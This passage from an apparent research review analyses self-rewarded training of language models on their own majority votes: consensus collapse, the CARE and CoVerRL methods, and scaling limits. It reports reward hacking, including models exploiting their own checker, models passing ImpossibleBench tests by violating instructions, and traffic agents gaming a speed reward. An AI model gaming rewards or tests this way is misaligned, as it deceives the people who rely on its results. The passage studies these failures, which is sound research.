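A correct vote has a gap of zero because the label would change nothing. A unanimous wrong answer also has a gap of zero, because the label changes all eight rewards from 1 to 0 and GRPO makes no update when all eight are equal. The gap is largest while the correct answer still appears among the samples, so labels chosen this way can stop a wrong consensus from forming but can't undo a complete one. This seriously limits their use for stronger models if more of those models' remaining errors are unanimous.

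Wang and colleagues used labels for 20% of the problems and majority votes for the others. Choosing which problems to label by the true gap, which requires the answer key, largely prevented collapse. Choosing them at random, by the spread of the answers or by low token probability did not, even when the researchers chose only among problems with wrong votes. So a model's uncertainty was a poor guide to which of its wrong votes would do the most damage.

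Their practical method, CARE, has to predict the gap before requesting a label. One small classifier estimates whether each vote is right from the model's internal activations, the lengths of the solutions and the spread of the answers. A second classifier estimates the gap for the doubtful votes. CARE trains on the votes rated most likely to be right, requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and discards the rest, more than half of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics tests.

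| Training labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true, chosen at random, plus votes | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true, chosen by the true gap, plus votes | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 71% of the gap between votes and true answers for the 1.7B model, 55% for the 4B model and 88% for the 8B model, so its benefit doesn't rise steadily with size. Because the paper aims for the best checkpoint, the evidence about collapse is in its training curves rather than these scores, and CARE's curves stay stable on all three models.

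The results are more dramatic on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. After training with votes alone, the 8B model scored 9.4%, down from 12.4% before training. With CARE it scored 91.0%, compared with 92.7% with all true answers. Greater size did not help here, as the smaller 4B model scored 26.3% with votes alone.

Bad votes did seem easier to recognise in larger models. The classifier that judges whether a vote is right was less accurate on the 1.7B model, so CARE could treat only 10% of that model's votes as reliable, compared with 25% for the larger models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's activations carry less information and that its training was less stable. The larger models may also have had more correct votes to find. Either way, the classifier still has to be trained on bought labels.

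### Checking arithmetic puzzles

A model might be able to supply the missing check itself if judging a solution is easier than finding one. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 25 + 3 × 7. This expression takes some searching to find but only one line of arithmetic to check.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression, judged whether it was valid, and received its own verdict as the reward. Both did much better on 1,000 new puzzles than when trained with a reward for confidence. Reward accuracy fell at around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. The researchers interpret the drop as the model trying to exploit its own checker. The true reward rose throughout.

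The rising true reward is stronger evidence than the reward accuracy, which is only known to be above 0.5 and so could include many wrong verdicts. He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, but here the model does the arithmetic. If it repeatedly makes the same error while checking, it can reward a wrong expression, whereas a program that evaluates the expression can't make that mistake.

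Instruction tuning helped at the same model size. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B started above 60% accuracy, already higher than the base model's final score, and rose to more than 80%. It worked with both checking prompts tested, while the base model worked only with the one that spelled out each step and told it not to look for a new solution. The comparison shows that following instructions matters for self-checking, but it doesn't test whether a 4B model judges solutions more accurately than a 1.7B one.

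Wrong answers are especially easy to detect in Countdown because a wrong expression gives the wrong number. In the perfect-squares problem, the checker has to work through the solution and notice that 45² is 2025, which is too large. Substituting the wrong answer, 9, into the question would not reveal the error.

### A checker trained on the votes

Pan and colleagues applied self-checking to ordinary mathematics problems, where judging a solution requires this kind of reasoning. They call a model's growing agreement on its own errors the "consensus trap". Their method, CoVerRL, trains one model to solve problems and check solutions at the same time, without giving it the correct answers.

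For each problem, the model writes 32 solutions and takes a majority vote on the answer. It then checks up to eight of the solutions that reached the majority answer, and the problem stays in the training set only if more than half of these checks judge the solution correct. The model is also rewarded for calling solutions with the majority answer correct and solutions with the rarest answer incorrect. When it calls a solution incorrect, it also practises revising it.

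During training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the checker went from filtering out about 22% of wrong solutions to nearly 50%, while discarding only about 5% of correct ones. Label accuracy reached almost 90%, compared with about 70% under ordinary voting. Much of that difference could come from leaving problems out. If 70% of the votes are right and the checker discards 5% of those and 50% of the wrong ones, about 82% of the remaining votes are right, even with no improvement in the votes themselves.

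Solving still improved. Compared with ordinary voting, average first-attempt accuracy across four tests was 3.8 points higher for the 1.7B model, 3.2 points higher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 2.7 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B. The gains were smaller for larger models, but three models from different families and generations can't establish a trend.

The next table compares how often two of the models solved problems correctly on the first attempt with how often they judged solutions correctly, before and after training with CoVerRL.

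| Model and test | Solving, before | Checking, before | Solving, after | Checking, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, MATH500 | 53.5% | 55.8% | 69.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, AMC | 24.6% | 28.5% | 36.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, AIME 2024 | 3.8% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 50.1% | 54.0% | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AMC | 25.5% | 30.9% | 47.6% | 70.9% |
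| Qwen2.5-7B, AIME 2024 | 5.2% | 12.9% | 14.6% | 58.8% |

If the models were judging their own first attempts, approving every answer would make their checking accuracy equal to their solving accuracy. Before training, both models' checking accuracy was only 2 to 8 points higher than that, so they probably approved most of their mistakes. The 7B model was not clearly better at checking, but the two models were also about equally good at solving the problems.

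After training, the 7B model was better than the 1.7B model at both solving and checking on all three tests. But on AIME 2024, the hardest test and the one where wrong answers were most common, a checker that rejected every solution would have scored about 90% for the 1.7B model and 85% for the 7B model, well above what either achieved. These figures imply that the 1.7B model approved at least 46% of its wrong solutions and the 7B model at least 31%.

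The checker has to be trained for the method to work. When Pan and colleagues left it out of the updates, the 1.7B model's first attempts on MATH500 scored 64.6%, slightly below the 65.1% from ordinary voting. Checkers can also collapse. With an earlier training method, the Llama checker came to reject nearly every solution, and accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to almost zero. With extended reasoning turned off, the 1.7B checker soon gave verdicts with no analysis. Both failures are easy to see without labels.

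### When the solver and the checker share a mistake

The main objection to self-checking is that the same model writes the solution and judges it. If it treats 1 as a prime number, it will make that mistake in both roles. CoVerRL could even reinforce the mistake, because when the majority answer is wrong, it rewards the checker for approving that answer. If the correct answer is the rarest one, it also rewards the checker for rejecting it.

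The best reply is that the checker learned to reject nearly half of the wrong solutions, even though its training treated every majority answer as correct. Most majority answers were correct, so the checker could learn to recognize sound reasoning and apply that to problems where the majority was wrong. This resembles Wilson and colleagues' argument about scattered errors and has the same weakness, because a misconception that affects many problems would appear in many of the solutions the checker learns to approve.

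Errors with more support among the samples were also harder to catch. Among majority answers with more than 20% of the samples, the checker rejected around 40% of the wrong ones after 100 steps. That threshold is far below consensus, and Pan and colleagues don't give a separate figure for errors that nearly all the samples share.

*Co-rewarding* attributes collapse to a related problem, where a model judging a question from a single view can treat its own consistency as evidence of correctness. According to He and colleagues, the remedy adds votes on a rephrased version of the question. This should expose wrong answers that depend on the wording, but a model that counts 1 as prime will probably do so however the question is phrased.

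*Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper by Song, Zhang and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on capability. It studies how much a model's outputs improve when the model filters or reweights them by its own judgements, an improvement it calls the generation-verification gap. Across several model families, one version of the gap grew steadily with pre-training compute. This supports the view that stronger models have more to gain from checking themselves. But the gap is an average over all kinds of errors, so it could grow because models catch more careless slips, even if they still approve their own misconceptions.

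The mix of errors changes with capability, which can lower the share that a checker catches. In the earlier invented example, the weaker model made 40 scattered errors and 10 consistent ones, and the stronger model made 5 and 10. Suppose both models' checkers catch 80% of the scattered errors and none of the consistent ones. The weaker model's checker then catches 32 of 50 errors, or 64%, and the stronger model's catches 4 of 15, or 27%. The stronger model still has fewer undetected errors, 11 compared with 18, but 10 of the 11 are answers that it gives every time. To reach 64%, the stronger model's checker would have to catch some of these consistent errors.

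## What can results from small models say about larger ones?

Most self-rewarded training experiments use models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and test them on mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, but their runs were too short to show whether it would collapse. Any conclusion about much larger models is therefore an extrapolation.

### What the experiments cover

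Three of the studies in the table below followed models until at least some of them failed. The fourth, *CoRE*, compares final scores. In it, Mehrish and Vascon (2026) trained seven models from four developers directly on test questions and compared majority voting with their own reward, which also takes into account how similar the solutions' reasoning is and how confident the model was in each.

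| Study | Model sizes | Families | Subjects | Training length | Repeated runs | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 1.5B–8B | Qwen, Llama, OLMo | Maths, arithmetic puzzles | Usually one pass (about 270 steps), at most about 1,000 steps | Three seeds, for the dataset-size test only | Tuned on a 1.7B model, then used for all |
| Rahman and colleagues | 1.5B–8B, with majority-vote results mainly for 1.5B–3B | Qwen, Llama | Maths, science, graph puzzles | 496 updates as standard, at least 846 in one run | Three runs, for the dataset-size test only | The same reinforcement learning settings for all |
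| Shafayat and colleagues | 7B in the main experiments | Qwen | Maths | At least 1,200 steps in the longest run | None stated in the main text | One standard configuration |
| Mehrish and Vascon | 1.5B and 7B among the maths-specialised models | Several, including Qwen and DeepSeek | Maths, science questions | Long enough for accuracy under voting to level off | Three seeds in every setting | The same sampling and update rule for each reward |

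He et al. report repeated runs for only one model, at 1.7B parameters. They give no estimate of how much the collapse step would vary between runs for the other models, which makes it harder to compare sizes.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Results from small models might show that the mechanism behind collapse exists at any size, that larger models collapse later (or sooner), or when a particular large model will collapse. Each of these is harder to establish than the one before.

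It's reasonable to expect that sharpening would also occur in a much larger model trained on its own majority votes, making its answers more consistent whether or not they were right. He and colleagues' Theorem 1 derives sharpening from only the reward, the drift penalty and the assumption that the same answer keeps winning, so the result doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Collapse under majority voting has also occurred in unrelated models, including Qwen, Llama and OLMo.

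The evidence better supports a general tendency to collapse than a rule that every model eventually does. In He and colleagues' runs, training on 32 problems never led to collapse, and adding a drift penalty prevented it when the reward was self-certainty, though these runs might have collapsed if they had continued longer.

A formula can also hold at every model size while its inputs change. Mehrish and Vascon derive when their reward can favor a correct answer that only a minority of samples give. Suppose 8 of 32 solutions are correct and the other 24 share one wrong answer. The method picks the correct answer only if the correct solutions support one another more than (24 − 1)/(8 − 1), or about 3.3, times as strongly as the wrong ones do. Similar reasoning alone can't achieve this, because the method's similarity scores range from 0.5 to 1, which allows a ratio of at most 2.

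The required ratio is lower when the model is more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones. If its average log-probability per token is higher by δ on the correct solutions, the required ratio is multiplied by e^(−δ/τ), where τ is a constant that the researchers choose. When δ is 1.2τ, the ratio drops from 3.3 to just under 1. The same rule would apply to a model of any size. But a larger model might have a larger δ, or it might be more confident in its wrong solutions, which would make δ negative and raise the required ratio. The formula doesn't predict δ, so researchers would have to measure it in the larger model.

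To measure how collapse changes with size, a study needs several models from one family with similar training, settings tuned for each size, repeated runs, and enough training for the models to fail. One pair of sizes is too few, because the larger model would last longer half the time even if size had no effect. Four sizes would fall in the predicted order by chance only one time in 24. No study here meets these conditions, and the pairs that He and colleagues tested gave conflicting results. The evidence about training quality is better, because Rahman and colleagues changed the training of a 3B model without changing its size.

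Predicting the time to collapse is harder still. Researchers would have to fit a curve to small models and then correctly predict when a larger model, left out of the fit, collapses. The current data are far from allowing this, as a rough calculation shows. The two Qwen3 models that He and colleagues trained collapsed at steps 280 and 383. If the collapse step grows as a power of the number of parameters, those results imply that a 70B model would collapse at about step 590. Their two Qwen2.5 models, which collapsed at steps 221 and 245, imply about step 290.

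These forecasts are also fragile. A weak drift penalty shifted the 1.7B model's collapse by about 40 steps. If Qwen2.5-7B had collapsed 40 steps earlier, the Qwen2.5 forecast for 70B would be about 180 steps, and size would seem to speed up collapse instead of delaying it.

### Comparing models at equal difficulty

A larger model has often had better training too, and it finds any fixed set of problems easier. If it lasts longer before collapsing on those problems, its size might be protecting it, or it might just have had an easier task. In the second case, the advantage would disappear on harder problems.

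Mehrish and Vascon's majority-vote results allow a rough check, but only of gains in accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of two Qwen2.5-Math models before and after training, averaged over three seeds. Levels 4 and 5 are the hardest problems in MATH-500.

| Test | 1.5B | Gain (points) | 7B | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 26.7% → 47.3% | 20.7 | 39.9% → 67.5% | 27.6 |
| MATH-500 | 31.0% → 71.7% | 40.7 | 47.9% → 85.0% | 37.1 |
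| MATH-500, level 4 | 31.5% → 60.9% | 29.4 | 46.3% → 78.6% | 32.3 |
| MATH-500, level 5 | 26.3% → 43.4% | 17.1 | 36.1% → 59.2% | 23.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.6% → 20.0% | 14.4 | 6.7% → 41.1% | 34.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 17.6% → 27.6% | 10.0 | 23.5% → 21.2% | −2.3 |

On the same test, the 7B model gained more in four of the six rows. But level 4 was about as hard for the 1.5B model as level 5 was for the 7B model, with starting scores of 31.5% and 36.1%, and there the smaller model gained more, 29.4 points against 23.2. On AIME, by contrast, the two models started almost level, and the 7B model gained about ten problems out of 30 while the 1.5B model gained about four.

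So when the models start at equal accuracy, the larger model's advantage disappears in one comparison but remains large in the other. Average accuracy is a crude way to match difficulty, because it doesn't show how often the correct answer wins the vote. Badly formatted answers may also have lowered the models' starting scores by different amounts. Training matters at least as much as size in these results. DeepSeek-Math-7B gained only 9.5 points on AMC, less than half as much as the much smaller Qwen model.

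A fairer test would choose problems for each model according to its own success rate. Rahman and colleagues did this to compare model families. Both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B eventually failed when trained with majority votes on science problems chosen this way. This is the closest anyone has come to a matched comparison of sizes, but the researchers didn't design it to compare how long the two models lasted before failing.

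Their problem selection would need to change before it could test for wrong consensus. It drops every problem with no correct answer in 16 attempts, including those where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. It also drops some problems the model can solve, since a model that is right 10% of the time has a 19% chance of missing all 16. A test of whether capability hides failure should keep the problems with no correct attempts and match the models on both accuracy and how strongly their samples agree.

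Matching can also be impossible if the models differ too much in ability. In Rahman and colleagues' graph puzzles, the smaller models solved nothing in 16 attempts, so only the 7B and 8B models could be trained on them. A series of comparisons between models of neighbouring sizes could get around this, using problems that both models in each pair sometimes solve.

If each model is trained on problems chosen to be equally hard for it, the larger model's set might also contain longer problems or different topics. Researchers could control for this by training both models on both sets. If the larger model lasted longer before collapsing on the same problems but not at matched difficulty, its advantage would come from finding the problems easier. If it lasted longer in both comparisons, something else about the model would be delaying collapse. The fixed benchmark is still useful in practice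 because it shows what happens when someone upgrades the model and keeps the old problems.

### From short answers to open-ended work

Agreement is easy to count in mathematics because a program can check whether two final answers are equal. He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no suitable rule for voting, and they exclude self-rewarding methods for general tasks from their study. Their conclusions therefore cover only some of the tasks people might want a capable model to learn through self-reward.

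For open-ended answers, a program has to decide which ones mean the same thing. A method called EMPO groups answers by meaning and rewards each one according to the size of its group. Suppose a model is asked several times why a bridge failed, and its answers include rusted bolts, corrosion in a joint, and poor maintenance. Under a strict grouping rule these are three different answers, but under a loose one they count as a consensus. Measured agreement therefore depends partly on the grouping rule, so two studies of the same model could report different amounts of agreement on wrong answers.

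Open-ended tasks can also have many good answers, which split the vote. If 60% of a model's samples are divided equally among six good plans and the other 40% all propose the same bad plan, the bad plan wins with 40% of the vote to 10% for each good plan. In mathematics, correct solutions usually share one final answer, so their votes count together. The vote may therefore be right less often in planning or writing than results from mathematics suggest.

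Open-ended tasks may also allow more ways to agree on a wrong answer. Two mistaken essays can agree by making the same common assumption, whereas mistaken calculations have to produce the same number. Vague answers are a particular risk, because a loose grouping rule can match them with almost anything. This is an argument rather than a finding, since none of the studies in the table tests majority-vote training on open-ended answers.

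The size trend found on maths tests doesn't necessarily carry over to science questions, even those with fixed options. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller of Mehrish and Vascon's two Qwen models gained 10 points and the larger one lost 2.3. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the smaller model may mainly have learned to give a valid answer, and its gain doesn't show that smaller models are better suited to science.

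Familiarity with the subject may matter more than size. In Rahman and colleagues' eight-problem runs with true answers, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to nearly reach its maximum reward on maths and 268 on science, while the 7B version took 150 on the less familiar graph puzzles. Size and subject both changed, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but a larger model doesn't necessarily take longer to get near its maximum reward when the task is unfamiliar.

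### The analogy with other imperfect rewards

Researchers have studied a related problem for longer, in which a model learns from a reward that only approximates what people want. The model is reward hacking if it earns the reward without doing what people intended. If more capable models reliably reward hacked more, that would be indirect evidence about self-rewarded training.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on imperfect rewards in tasks such as traffic control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability by changing, for example, network size and training length. More capable agents often scored higher on the imperfect reward and lower on the true one. One traffic task rewarded average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Larger networks learned to hold cars back on a slip road, which kept the motorway fast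 but lengthened the waiting cars' journeys. Some of these changes came suddenly as capability increased, so extrapolating from weaker agents would not have predicted them.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found smoother behaviour in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They trained language models against a reward model, a network that scores answers, and used a larger reward model in place of human judgement to measure true quality. As training continued, true quality rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in true quality with

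R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not a drift penalty). True quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). The second distance is always e, or about 2.7, times the first, whatever the constants are. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which is the kind of regularity that predicting the time to collapse would need. Nobody has established a similar curve for self-rewarded training.

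Gao, Schulman and Hilton's results also don't support a simple rule that larger models hack more. They compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward models. The larger one started with better answers and gained less, but the true quality of both peaked at about the same KL divergence. Larger reward models allowed more improvement before quality fell.

More recent work with language models finds some link between capability and reward hacking. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by violating them. Stronger models generally passed more often. This result qualifies He and colleagues' argument that external rewards stay reliable as models improve because a checker such as a compiler doesn't get worse. The tests run just as reliably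 for every model, but a stronger model may be better at finding ways to pass them without doing the intended task.

Not every fixed, imperfect reward contains a clever shortcut for a model to discover. The deliberately wrong labels that Rahman and colleagues used in a 2026 paper contained none, so a greater ability to find shortcuts was no disadvantage. On maths, the Qwen models, which had stronger mathematical training, withstood more wrong labels than Llama did.

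All of these rewards stay the same during training, whereas a self-generated reward changes with the model, so the analogy fails on this point. Using a larger model in majority-vote training changes both the model that learns and the source of its reward. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's terms, that is closer to enlarging the language model and the reward model together than to enlarging the language model alone. Their results for reward models would then suggest that larger models can improve further before they get worse, while the traffic experiment suggests the opposite, so the forecast depends on which analogy we choose.

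The traffic reward also takes more skill to exploit than a majority-vote reward. The traffic agents had to discover that blocking a slip road raised the average speed, and the smaller networks didn't discover this. Answering 1 to every problem takes no such skill, so a weak model can exploit a majority-vote reward as completely as a strong one. We can therefore infer little about same-answer collapse from evidence that capability helps models find exploits.

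Researchers could measure the effect of the changing reward by training models of several sizes twice, once with votes fixed at the start and once with votes that update as usual. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed votes made their 7B model much more stable, but one model isn't enough to tell whether that benefit grows or shrinks with size. If larger models took longer to collapse only with fixed votes, their better initial answers would be helping, but feedback from changing votes would be cancelling that advantage. If they also took longer to collapse with updated votes, there would be more reason to expect the delay to continue at larger sizes.
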